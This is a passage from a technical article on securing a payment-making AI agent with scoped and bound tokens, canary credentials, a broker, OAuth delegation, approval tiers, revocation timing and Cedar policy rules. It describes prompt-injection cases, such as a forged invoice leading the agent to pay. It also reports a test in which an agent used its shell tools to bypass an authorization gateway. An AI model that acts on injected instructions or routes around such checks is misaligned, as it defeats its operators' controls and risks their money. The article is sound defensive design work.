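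- **Fast use.** Software can send ten €500 payments in a few seconds and use up the whole daily limit before the token expires.
- **Repeated requests.** The LiteLLM malware also tried to install a lasting backdoor, according to FutureSearch. Malware that stays on the agent's machine can use the agent's identity to ask for a new token every minute.
- **Lasting effects.** A payment does not reverse itself when the token expires. If the token's scope allows it, an attacker could also create a new long-lived key.
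- **Misuse by the agent itself.** An agent that follows instructions in a forged invoice is using a valid token in the normal way.

A short-lived publishing token might not have protected LiteLLM if the scanner had still shared an environment with the release step, because malicious code in that environment could have used the token immediately. The company's plan also puts tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

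### Binding a token to a key

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), is an IETF standard that ties a token to one holder. CB4A uses it to protect tokens that could be stolen from the agent's memory.

The agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends with its token request. The server that issues the token binds it to the public key. From then on, the software must attach a new proof, signed with the private key, to every request. The proof covers the request's web address and method, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short computed fingerprint) of the token. The service checks that the signature matches the key bound to the token. A thief who has only the token cannot produce that signature, so the service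 refuses the thief's request.

This protection depends on the private key staying private. If the key is in an ordinary file next to the token, malware can take both. Hardware or a protected software module can prevent copying, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes hardware-held keys for agents. Even then, malicious code running inside the agent's software can request signatures while the software is online. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere, unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value the server recently supplied.

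A DPoP proof also does not cover the body of the request, which would normally contain a payment's amount. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a valid proof also does not show that the agent had a good reason to act. The forged €480 invoice, for example, would still lead to a correctly signed payment.

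Dantuluri and Sundi tested a related design that binds tokens to the agent's workload identity. Their broker resisted eleven attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In another test, however, a stolen token worked because the attacker could also present the victim's identity. Security therefore depends on protecting the identity or the private key instead of the token. This is easier because the agent never has to send the private key to anyone.

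This works only if the service supports DPoP. For services that don't, Hartman has the broker's proxy check the proof before adding the real credential.

### Signs that a credential has escaped

A service can't distinguish a stolen key from one used legitimately, so the company needs other ways to notice a theft. One is to plant canary credentials, which look genuine but have no legitimate use. CB4A puts them in the credential store, where any access raises an alarm and ends the session. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that a stolen canary can also raise an alert when the thief tries to use it, even if nobody noticed the break-in. The alert may also reveal the attacker's systems.

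Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of catching an attacker who takes one credential at random from those the model can see:

P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials, *k* is the number of canaries, and *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked canary. With four real credentials, four canaries and a perfect detector, the chance is 50%. Twelve canaries raise it to 75%, and a detector that misses one leaked canary in ten lowers that to 67.5%.

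The formula assumes that the thief cannot tell the credentials apart. If a configuration file labels one as the bank key, the thief can take that one and the canaries are useless. Canaries made from a template may also stand out, because real credentials carry names and settings that fit the organization. A proxy makes canaries more effective because it leaves no real service keys on the agent's machine, so every apparent bank key that a thief finds there is a canary.

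The other way to notice a theft is to compare the service's records with the broker's. Hartman recommends an alert for any call that did not come through the proxy or use a token from the broker. Suppose the bank shows 13 payments under the agent's client identifier on a day when the broker approved 12. The company has to investigate whether somebody has a copy of the key, the agent has found a way around the broker, or the broker lost a record.

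The comparison reveals a theft only after the money has gone, and it works only if the agent has its own client identifier at the bank. If finance staff use the same identifier, their payments will look like thefts, and a real theft could be mistaken for one of their payments. The comparison also needs to match individual payments, not only tokens, since a thief might use one valid token to pay twice.

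### The broker as a target

One objection to a broker is that it puts all the keys in one place. LiteLLM shows the danger. It is a gateway that holds keys for many services, much like a broker's proxy, and attackers chose it for their malware. Hartman accepts the objection and rates a compromise of the delivery point as critical, the highest severity in his list of threats. To limit the damage, he has the delivery point erase each key after use and run in a locked-down environment with restricted network access. The key must still be in memory briefly while the delivery point obtains a token, a risk he calls irreducible.

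The value of the trade depends on how much harder the broker is to break into than an agent. Suppose a company has ten agents, each holding one key and each with a 5% chance of compromise in a year. The company can expect to lose half a key a year. If a broker holds all ten keys and has a 1% chance of compromise, the expected loss falls to a tenth of a key a year, but a single compromise would lose all ten. If the broker's chance of compromise were also 5%, the expected loss would still be half a key a year, with the added risk of losing all ten at once.

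These percentages are invented, but a broker is probably the safer place because it does not read suppliers' emails or run commands that a model has chosen, and it can be a small program with few dependencies. That advantage disappears if the company builds it like an ordinary agent tool, with automatic updates and dozens of plugins. A hosted broker adds another form of concentration, because one provider holds many customers' keys.

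The company could also run a separate broker for the bank key, so that an attacker who breaks into the broker for the mailbox and chat channel cannot move money. It could also ask the bank to enforce the €5,000 daily limit on the supplier-payments account. A thief with the real bank key would then face the same limit as the agent, provided the key cannot be used to change it.

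## Delegating, approving and revoking access

A broker can pass on only the authority that somebody has given the agent. The invoice agent's power to pay suppliers might come from a finance manager who has it herself. If she gave the agent her password, it could do everything she can, and the payment service could not distinguish her payments from the agent's. She could cut the agent off only by changing the password. OAuth avoids these problems by giving the agent its own token, with limited access and an expiry time.

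### How a user's authority reaches the agent

OAuth separates the service that issues tokens, called the authorization server, from the services that accept them. In their AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorization code flow when a user delegates authority to an agent:

1. The agent's software sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, along with the access it is requesting.
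2. She logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the request. The agent never receives her login details.
3. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser.
4. The agent's software returns the code directly to the authorization server and proves the agent's identity with its own short-lived credential. Someone who copied the code from the browser could not do this.
5. The authorization server issues an access token, which the software presents to the payment service.

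The token is often a signed document with named fields. Four of them describe the delegation:

| Field | Meaning | Value for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | The agent | Invoice agent |
| `sub` | The user or system it acts for | Finance manager |
| `aud` | The service that should accept the token | Payment service |
| `scope` | The kind of access | `payments:write` |

The purchase-order service should reject this token because `aud` names a different service. The payment service must consider both the agent and the manager when it decides whether to allow a request.

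An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user involved. If the manager leaves the company, access that depends on her authority should end that day, while access that an administrator granted to the agent itself can continue.

This flow comes from revision 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, published in July 2026. The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on workload identity, adopted the draft in September, and the draft's status page now lists draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. The group now controls the text, but adoption does not make it a standard.

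### Fixing the amount in a token

An access token usually works for many payments. The payment service may consist of several programs, such as one that receives requests, one that checks suppliers and one that instructs the bank. If these programs pass the token to one another, a copy may end up in a log file or crash report, where an attacker could find it and use it for a larger payment.

Token exchange replaces a token with one meant for the next service. For example, a payment tool sends the agent's token to the authorization server and gets back a token for the bank. Kasselman and colleagues warn against forwarding the original token.

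Inside a single service, they recommend transaction tokens. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2023) proposed these to the IETF's OAuth group. When the agent requests a €430 payment, the payment service exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which contains the amount, the identities involved, a unique transaction number and details of the caller, such as its network address. A thief who finds the token cannot raise its amount to €4,300, use it for another payment or present it as an access token.

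The amount is set only after the request arrives, so if a forged invoice leads the agent to request €4,300, the transaction token will contain that amount. The policy engine therefore needs to check the amount before the token is issued. Transaction tokens also work mainly within one trust domain, a set of systems under common control, so the company's token would not be valid at the bank. A separate proposal would use transaction tokens to obtain access across domains.

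### What a scope leaves out

A scope such as `payments:write` doesn't limit the amount or the payee. The company could define a scope called `payments:write:max500`, but it would need another for each combination of amount, currency and payee.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds a field for structured conditions, `authorization_details`. A constructed entry for the invoice agent could look like this:

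```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "currency": "EUR",
  "max_amount": 500,
  "payee": "account_on_file"
}
```

In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go further and use this field to hold a rule written in the policy language Rego. One example rule lets an agent add an item to a shopping cart if the amount is at most 50. The service evaluates the rule on every request, and the ordinary scope still sets the outer limit.

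In this design, the agent's software submits the rule it wants. The authorization server must check that rule against the company's own policy, because someone could trick the agent into submitting a rule that allows €50,000. Enforcing the daily limit still requires a running total, which neither the scope nor the entry above provides.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to handle small invoices. The easiest way to give the sub-agent access is to share the invoice agent's own token, but then the payment service cannot tell the two apart. Karthik Rampalli described this problem at the IETF's July 2026 meeting and proposed recording each step of a delegation separately.

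Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign a delegation receipt before the agent starts. It lists allowed and prohibited actions and the period in which they apply. An agent can issue a narrower receipt to a sub-agent without another signature from the user, under these rules:

- The sub-agent's permitted actions must be a strict subset of the parent's. An identical set is not allowed.
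- Every prohibition on the parent also applies to the sub-agent, which may have additional ones.
- The sub-agent's receipt cannot start earlier or end later than the parent's.
- By default, the chain may include at most three handoffs before the user has to sign again.

If the invoice agent gives the sub-agent €200 of its €500 limit per payment, the sub-agent's limit is the smaller number:

min(€500, €200) = €200

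The sub-agent can pay an invoice for €180 but must refuse one for €240, even though the invoice agent could pay it. It may give another agent a limit of €100, but not €300.

Nelson's receipts can't enforce the €200 limit on their own, because each permitted action consists of only an operation and a resource. A receipt for "pay" from "supplier-payments account" would count as narrower than the invoice agent's own authority, which also covers reading email and looking up orders, but it would not contain the limit. The company could put the limit in the optional metadata, but a verifier must ignore metadata it does not recognize. The limit therefore belongs in `authorization_details` or in the policy engine's rules for the sub-agent.

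Narrowing each agent's authority also does not limit what several agents can do together. If the invoice agent has a daily limit of €5,000 and creates ten sub-agents with daily limits of €4,000 each, every sub-agent has less authority than its parent, but together they could spend €40,000 a day. They all need to draw on the same daily total.

The detailed verification procedure also compares a receipt only with its immediate parent. A compromised agent could issue an overly broad receipt that nobody uses, then derive a second receipt from it. The second would pass because it is narrower than the first, even if it exceeds the user's original grant. A verifier should check every step back to the user. The draft is also inconsistent about how long the chain can be, since the rule for creating receipts rejects the third handoff and the verification rule accepts it.

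OAuth tokens can also record a chain of agents. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that the core profile does not standardize a signed history of the keys that earlier agents used, and proposes an extension that would add receipts for those earlier steps.

### Platforms that host many agents

Some companies create a separate agent for each chat channel or code repository. The people who create these agents usually can't issue credentials for the services the agents use. According to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), companies end up sharing one credential among all their agents, and the services can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents the draft as a personal exploration, and many of its sections are still placeholders.

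Under this proposal, an administrator sets up trust once. The administrator tells a service's authorization server to accept agents from the company's own issuer on the hosting platform, an issuer that no other customer shares. After that, new agents need no registration:

1. The platform gives each new agent a permanent identifier that it will never reuse.
2. When the agent needs access, the platform signs a short-lived statement with its identifier and properties, such as its group and role.
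3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues an access token, even if it has never encountered this agent before.
4. The service uses its own table to convert the agent's properties into permissions. For example, the role "invoice payer" could permit payments of up to €500.

The service can now record each agent separately, but it relies on the platform to describe agents truthfully. Someone who took over the platform's signing key could invent an agent with any role in the table. The table would still limit each payment to €500, but a daily limit for each agent would not stop an attacker who could invent a hundred agents. The service therefore also needs a limit for the whole company.

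Carleton's draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf. It does not provide a way to pass on the finance manager's authority.

### Why a click is not authorization

Many agent programs pause before a sensitive action and ask the user to click "Approve". Kasselman and colleagues do not accept that click as authorization and require a verifiable grant from the authorization server. The program both displays the question and reports the answer, so, for example, a payment service cannot tell whether anyone clicked or whether the screen showed the correct amount.

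Suppose the company changes its policy so that the agent can pay a €740 invoice with the manager's approval. The authorization server could send a notification to her phone using CIBA, an OpenID protocol for approval on a separate device. If she approves, the server issues the token. A compromised harness could still request approval, but it could not forge her answer.

CIBA starts with a request from the agent's software, but the need for approval may become clear only mid-task, when the payment service receives the amount. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) lets the service request approval for a particular operation. Lombardo explains in *Assembly Required* that the service returns a signed challenge, which the agent passes to client software that takes it to the authorization server. That server obtains the approval and issues a token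 for this transaction only.

The company also needs to know what the manager saw. Liu and colleagues propose that the authorization server sign a record of what the screen showed and how the user confirmed it. If the screen showed €74 and the agent paid €740, an auditor could find the difference.

### Three approval tiers

Asking the manager about every request would soon overwhelm her. In CB4A, the broker design from the previous section, Hartman (2026) divides requests into three tiers. The examples in the last column are invented.

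| Tier | Requests | Approval | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, already authorized and consistent with past behavior | Automatic, in under 10 milliseconds | €430 to a regular supplier |
| 2 | Moderate risk or unusual | A person responds to a notification; no answer within five minutes means denial by default | First payment to a new supplier |
| 3 | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves with a security key or passkey; codes by text message or authenticator app are not enough | €740, if policy permits it with approval |

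Hartman sends requests to the person or team responsible for the agent or the service, because they know what normal behavior looks like. If the approval system fails, tier 1 requests continue and the broker denies the others.

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could also design a workflow to generate a flood of requests, and recommends a minimum interval between them. Hartman proposes four countermeasures:

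- limit how many approval requests an agent can make in a given period
- flag changes in the pattern of requests
- require a break after a certain number of consecutive approvals
- occasionally send a harmless request that looks suspicious, to check whether the approver is paying attention

These measures have drawbacks. A limit on requests could delay legitimate invoices at the end of the month, and test requests add to the interruptions. Hartman acknowledges that technical controls cannot fully solve the problem.

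### One payment or a batch

Suppose the company wants a person to approve even routine payments, and the agent pays 12 invoices a day. Approving each one separately would interrupt a manager about 250 times in a month with 21 working days. The manager could instead approve a list of 12 invoices at the end of the day, or authorize the agent each morning to make any payments within its limits.

| What the manager approves | Requests per day | Most that one careless approval could cost |
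|---|---|---|
| Each payment | 12 | €500 |
| A fixed list of invoices | 1 | The total on the list, up to €5,000 |
| Any payments within the limits | 1 | €5,000 |

Approving payments one at a time limits the damage from a single mistake, but the repetition makes mistakes more likely. If the manager approves a fixed list instead, she can compare invoices and spot duplicates. The list must include each supplier, bank account and amount, and the grant must cover only those payments. Otherwise, the agent could add or change an invoice after she approved the list.

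When she authorizes the agent each morning, she has nothing to review because the invoices haven't arrived yet. Her authorization renews the agent's limits for another day, which is useful if she wants its access to end whenever she stops renewing it, but it would not help her catch a forged invoice.

A fixed list is probably best for routine invoices, with separate approval for unusual ones such as a first payment to a new supplier. This assumes the manager will read one list of 12 invoices more carefully than 12 separate requests. The company can check this by occasionally adding an obviously wrong invoice and seeing whether she removes it.

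### How long revocation takes

An agent whose access has been revoked can keep using a service until the revocation reaches that service or the agent's token expires. A payment service can often check a signed token without contacting the authorization server, so it may accept a revoked token until it expires. The service could check every request with the authorization server, but then payments would stop whenever that server was down.

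Kasselman and colleagues recommend sending revocation signals through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system notify others when a user's session ends, an account closes or someone may have stolen a token. A service that receives a notification must stop using any cached decision or token that is no longer valid. Until the notification arrives, the service may continue to use them.

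Suppose the finance manager revokes the invoice agent's access at 10:00. The longest delay depends on how the payment service finds out:

| Method | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Service accepts a one-hour token until it expires | 60 minutes |
| Platform stops signing statements, which last 5 minutes and can each yield a 10-minute token | 15 minutes |
| Service checks a revocation log every 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
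| Service checks a revocation log every minute | 1 minute |
| Service asks the authorization server about each request | Almost none |

The 15-minute delay follows from Carleton's design. If the platform signs a five-minute statement just before 10:00, the agent could exchange it just before 10:05 for a ten-minute token, which would work until almost 10:15. The statement's lifetime matches the draft's example, but the token's lifetime is an assumption.

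Nelson recommends checking the log for revocations every minute in real-time systems and every five minutes for batch work. Caching decisions can lengthen the delay before a revocation takes effect. If the service checks the log every minute but keeps each "allow" for two minutes, an "allow" issued just before the check could remain in use for up to three minutes after the revocation. If the service clears its cache when it learns of the revocation, as Kasselman and colleagues require, the delay is at most one minute.

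Even a one-minute delay in revoking access may be too long to prevent a loss, because software can use up the daily limit in seconds. The spending limit caps the first day's loss, and revocation mainly prevents losses on later days. If the manager revokes access at 11:55 p.m. and the revocation takes 15 minutes to take effect, the agent could spend up to €5,000 before midnight and up to €5,000 more after the limit resets.

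The company also has to revoke the sub-agents' access. Nelson's protocol offers optional cascading revocation, in which canceling the invoice agent's receipt also cancels every receipt derived from it. Without cascading, the sub-agent can continue paying invoices of up to €200, because the verifier checks the parent's signature but not whether the user has revoked the parent. Cascading should be the normal choice after a suspected compromise. The protocol also requires the agent to abort a payment in progress when revocation arrives, but aborting cannot recall an instruction that the bank has already accepted.

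Signals can also fail without anyone noticing. If a notification in Nelson's design does not identify a receipt, the software logs the notification but revokes nothing. The company should therefore test revocation by canceling a test agent's access and measuring how long its requests still succeed.

### Existing standards or new protocols

Lombardo, who co-wrote AIMS, argues that agents do not need a new set of identity and authorization protocols. He considers an agent a workload, like other software that needs an identity and access to services, and says the industry has an "assembly gap" because people have not combined the standards they already have. Established standards have been tested for years, and services that already support OAuth can extend it more easily than adopt a new system. Lombardo accepts that some pieces are missing, including mid-task approval and transaction tokens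 that work across organizations, and he points to drafts that extend OAuth to fill these gaps.

Others doubt that combining standards is enough. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a problem statement for the WIMSE group, finds that current mechanisms do not adequately limit or verify authority that passes through several agents in different organizations. Nelson also objects that existing protocols assume the operator represents the user's wishes honestly. If the operator changes the agent's instructions after the user agrees, an OAuth token will not reveal the change, but a signed receipt containing a hash of the original instructions could. Nelson's company offers a hosted version of the protocol, and Lombardo works for Amazon's cloud business, so both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

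According to minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026), Yaron Sheffer supported adopting the AIMS draft but compared it to a "shopping list of standards" and wanted a clearer explanation of how its workload-identity and OAuth parts interact. At the July meeting, one participant opposed adoption for now, saying the draft conflated definitions, and another disputed that every agent is a workload.

In *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, Sweeney (2026) argues that OAuth extensions already address the individual problems, but that no specification defines how they fit together for agents. He proposes a new protocol that combines them.

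Whether existing standards are enough depends on who has to trust whom. For the invoice agent, the company is both the user and the operator, so existing OAuth standards cover most of what it needs. The company still has to add a running total for the daily limit and a reliable way to approve a payment during a task. If the agent handed invoices to another company's agent, the two companies would have to settle more by private agreement, because the first would need proof that the other's agent had stayed within the authority it was given.

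## Deciding each request with a policy engine

An access token identifies the agent and the person it acts for, but the policy engine must decide whether the agent may make this €430 payment at this point in the day. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a good example because its decision procedure is short and its developers have proved several of its properties.

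### From a request to allow or deny

Cedar's documentation divides a request into four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it affects, and the context, which holds any other information used by the rules. When the invoice agent asks to pay a supplier, the resource is the supplier-payments account, and the context contains the amount, the receiving bank account, the supplier, the purchase order and the total the agent has already paid that day.

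A `permit` rule grants access and a `forbid` rule takes it away. The engine evaluates the rules and combines the results:

1. If any `forbid` rule is true, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` rule is true, the answer is allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is deny.

Here is a constructed rule set for the invoice agent, with amounts in cents:

```
// pay-invoice
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
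  action == Action::"PayInvoice",
  resource == Account::"supplier-payments"
)
when {
  context.amount <= 50000 &&
  context.paidToday + context.amount <= 500000 &&
  context.payeeAccount == context.supplier.accountOnFile &&
  context.order.approved
};

// look-up-order
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"LookUpOrder",
  resource is PurchaseOrder
);

// supplier-on-hold
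forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"PayInvoice",
  resource
)
when { context.supplier.onHold };
```

The last rule is new and lets the finance staff stop all payments to a supplier during a dispute. The mailbox and the chat channel would need two more `permit` rules.

Suppose the agent has already paid €3,900 today and sends one of these four requests. Each payment is for an approved order and goes to the account on file.

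| Request | `pay-invoice` | `supplier-on-hold` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €430 to a supplier in good standing | True | False | Allow |
| Pay €740 to the same supplier | False | False | Deny |
| Change a purchase order | Does not match | Does not match | Deny |
| Pay €430 to a supplier on hold | True | True | Deny |

The engine denies the request to change a purchase order because no rule permits it, even though none forbids it. In the last row, the prohibition overrides a permission that would otherwise have applied.

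Cedar also returns the rules that determined the answer. For the supplier on hold, that rule is `supplier-on-hold`. For the €740 invoice and the purchase-order change, the list is empty, so the finance staff would need a fuller denial record to learn why those requests were denied.

Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. If a new supplier's record has no `onHold` field, the prohibition produces an error and is skipped, so the permission still applies and the payment goes through. Cedar's designers chose this behavior because one faulty rule could otherwise block every request in a working application. For payments, the company should make the opposite choice. Cedar reports errors along with its answer, so the enforcement point can deny any request that produces one. The company can also run Cedar's validator, which checks the rules against a declared list of fields, before the rules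 go into use.

### Who supplies the facts

A correct rule can give a wrong answer if someone falsifies its inputs. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates this with a discount rule. The customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model cannot change, but the model supplies the order quantity in its tool call.

The invoice agent's model can safely supply the amount, provided the enforcement point sends that same amount to the bank. The model must not supply `paidToday`, the account on file or the hold status. The enforcement point should look these up itself. An attacker who could set `paidToday` to zero would have the full €5,000 daily limit available for every payment. The enforcement point has to keep the running total anyway, because Cedar stores no state between requests.

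AWS's agent service, AgentCore, runs Cedar at a gateway between agents and their tools, a feature that has been generally available since March 2026. When the gateway lists the tools available to an agent, it omits any that the rules would always deny. A model is less likely to attempt a refund if its list has no refund tool, but the gateway still has to check each call.

### Relationships as stored facts

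The payment rule tests attributes, which are properties of the request and of the things it names. Attributes work well for checking an amount or a bank account, but they are clumsier for deciding which of 40,000 purchase orders an agent may read when teams and projects change every week.

In 2019, Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, described how Google handles this for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services. Zanzibar stores each relationship as a fact in the form `object#relation@user`. The "user" can be one person or program, or everyone who has a certain relation to another object. Three facts could let the invoice agent read an order:

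```
team:payables#member@invoice-agent
folder:belgium#viewer@team:payables#member
order:7731#viewer@folder:belgium#viewer
```

The agent belongs to the payables team, the team's members can view the Belgium folder, and anyone who can view the folder can view order 7731. To check a request, Zanzibar starts from the order and follows the facts until it finds the agent or runs out of facts to follow. A general rule that every order inherits the viewers of its folder can replace the third fact.

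The agent can therefore gain permission through a change that nobody made with it in mind. If someone gives the payables team access to another folder, the agent can read that folder too. Removing the agent from the team ends its access to thousands of orders at once.

| | Attribute rules | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| What people maintain | A few rules and the data they test | Many stored facts and a few rules for following them |
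| Good for | Amounts, times, payee accounts | Ownership, sharing, nested groups |
| Typical mistake | A wrong condition | An outdated or overly broad fact |

The company can use both group membership and attributes to decide requests, because Cedar policies can test both. OpenFGA is an open-source system built on Zanzibar's design (OpenFGA, *What is Google Zanzibar?*), and Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, rewrote two of its example applications as Cedar policies. Open Policy Agent, another widely used engine, applies rules written in Rego, a more general language, to any structured data.

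Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, measured Cedar as about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. The difference in speed matters for a web application with heavy traffic, but it hardly matters for an agent whose model takes seconds to choose each call.

### When a relationship is out of date

A relationship check can give the wrong answer if the engine uses an old copy of the facts. Google keeps copies in more than 30 locations, and changes take time to reach them. Suppose a manager removes the invoice agent from the payables team at 10:00, and a colleague adds a confidential order to the Belgium folder at 10:01. A server using a copy from 9:59 would still find the agent on the team and let it read the new order. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

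Zanzibar solves this with a token called a zookie, which encodes a time. When the colleague saves the order, the application obtains a zookie and stores it with the order. Later checks on that order include the zookie, and Zanzibar must use facts at least as recent as the encoded time, so the 9:59 copy is too old. Most checks can still use a nearby copy, so they remain fast.

This protects new content, but an order saved last week could stay readable for a short time after 10:00. Payments need a stricter check, so the company should check the latest facts before it moves money, as Zanzibar does when a user wants to change content. These checks are slower because they often have to contact another region.

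A zookie also can't correct a fact that is wrong at the source. If the company retires an agent and nobody deletes its team membership, every copy of the data will still list the agent as a member.

### Logging a decision so that someone can recompute it

An auditor who wants to know whether the engine applied the policy correctly needs to run the decision again. For the €430 payment, a sufficient log entry could look like this:

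```json
{
  "decision_id": "0305-017",
  "time": "2026-03-05T14:05:09+01:00",
  "engine_version": "4.5.0",
  "policy_version": 3,
  "principal": "invoice-agent",
  "action": "PayInvoice",
  "resource": "supplier-payments",
  "context": {
    "amount": 43000,
    "paidToday": 390000,
    "payeeAccount": "acct-8842",
    "supplier": {"id": 214, "accountOnFile": "acct-8842", "onHold": false},
    "order": {"id": 7731, "approved": true}
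  },
  "result": "allow",
  "determining_rules": ["pay-invoice"]
}
```

The auditor loads version 3 of the policy, submits the recorded request and compares the results. Every condition holds, so the auditor should also get "allow". If the entry contained only the supplier's number, the auditor would have to look up the hold status, which might have changed since March.

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a similar record, with the input, the result, the policy revision and the time. Rego rules can call other services while they run, so the log can also save the replies for later replay. However, an administrator can write rules that drop certain decisions from the log, or limit the number of entries per second, in which case the engine discards any excess. The engine also removes the saved replies from an entry too large to upload. The company should turn off dropping and rate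 limits for payment decisions, and test that its largest entries are uploaded complete.

When a decision depends on relationships, the log should include each fact the engine used. Recording only the time of the check is riskier, because a system such as Zanzibar keeps old versions of its facts only for a period that each application sets. With a 30-day period, nobody could recompute a January decision in April.

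A denial is harder to recompute because it depends on there being no path from the order to the agent. The auditor needs a complete snapshot of the relevant relationships at the time of the denial, since a partial list of facts doesn't rule out the existence of others.

Storage space is a weak reason not to keep a complete record of each decision. The prototype in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) stores the request, its context, the policy version, the approvals and the outcome together, and a typical record takes 11.2 KB. At that size, 100 decisions a day would need about 400 MB a year.

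Recomputing a decision checks the engine's logic but not its inputs. If the counter recorded €3,900 when the agent had paid €4,900, the auditor would get the same "allow" as the engine.

### What a proof about the rules covers

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible request. Cedar has separate proofs about its engine and about the rules a company writes.

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe how they wrote a compact model of the Cedar policy engine in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and proved seven properties. These include that the engine denies requests by default, that prohibitions override permissions, and that the order of the rules doesn't change the answer. They also proved that evaluation always ends.

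Customers run a separate Rust program, roughly nine times as long as the model. The proofs do not cover this program directly, so the team generates millions of random policies and requests and checks that the program and the model produce the same results. The team found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs, and 21 more across Cedar's components through random testing.

A company can also analyze its own rules with Cedar's analysis tool, which turns them into logical formulas. A solver then searches every possible request for one that breaks a stated property. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, a check took 75 milliseconds on average.

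Suppose an auditor asks whether `pay-invoice` ever allows an amount outside the range from one cent to €500. It does, because the rule doesn't require a positive amount, so a payment of minus €4,000 meets every condition. Even if the bank rejected that payment, a gate that had already added it to the running total would let the agent pay out an extra €4,000 that day. Adding `context.amount > 0` fixes the rule, and the solver can confirm that no other exception remains.

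The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. If someone edits the hold rule so that it applies only to payments above €200, the new version lets a €180 payment through to a supplier on hold, even though the extra condition may look like a tightening. In a similar example from AWS, the analysis labels the new version "more permissive".

The solver can't determine what the company intended, though. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid and contradicts nothing, so a general check for errors would pass it. *AutoCedar* (2026) addresses this by having people review a list of requirements, then checking the policy against each one. The problem matters more now that language models write policies from plain-language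 instructions, as in AgentCore and in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026).

The analysis tools can also contain mistakes. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that a small error in translating policies into formulas can silently invalidate an analysis, and presents a framework for proving the analyses themselves correct.

These proofs apply only to requests that reach the engine. An agent that finds a working bank key can bypass the engine without making any of the proofs false.

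### Keeping the engine off the agent's host

Sai Varun Kodathala, who built the *aiAuthZ* gateway, saw such a bypass in testing. He connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

An agent that can run commands on the policy engine's machine might edit the rules, stop the engine or read its keys. Moving the engine to another machine solves this problem, but the company must also close off routes that bypass it. Kodathala suggests three measures for doing so, from weakest to strongest: a program that checks the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, a network whose only exit is the gateway, and a broker that keeps all credentials at the gateway.

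By default, the gateway only returns a verdict and relies on the agent's software to obey it, so compromised software that held a bank key could ignore a "deny". The invoice agent's payments therefore need the optional mode, in which the gateway forwards permitted calls itself.

*aiAuthZ* establishes who is asking by having each user sign every message with a secret key. A tool call must cite the most recent verified message and gets only the authority of the user who signed it, so a stranger gains no authority by writing "the owner has approved this". The gateway then checks the user's role, the call's arguments and the number of recent calls.

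Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers tried to misuse live agents. He ran each attack five times and counted a model as refusing only if it never attempted the dangerous call. The models that completed all eight attacks refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any model, and each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

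The zero is unsurprising because the test policy denied those tools to everyone except the owner and, as Kodathala acknowledges, a rule that denies a tool will obviously block it. The finding is useful because the result no longer depends on the choice of model.

In a second comparison, on nine incidents from the same study, the full gateway blocked all nine, a version that checked only arguments blocked four, and a version with only delegation tokens blocked none. In the five incidents that only the full gateway blocked, an attacker impersonated the owner and used a tool that the owner may use. Kodathala wrote the two reduced versions himself, in the style of other systems, so the comparison shows what each component contributes, not how those systems would perform.

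Signed messages would help the invoice agent less, because a supplier's email can mislead it without impersonating anyone. The agent's protection has to come from the limits on amount and payee.

### What each layer adds

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured several layers of protection on the same requests. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 555 were legitimate requests that the system should allow. The rest were harmless requests that broke a rule. A request had to pass up to four checks:

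- **Policy:** rules on roles, restricted data, delegated trust and tenants, which are customers whose data the system keeps separate
- **Risk:** a score no higher than a chosen threshold
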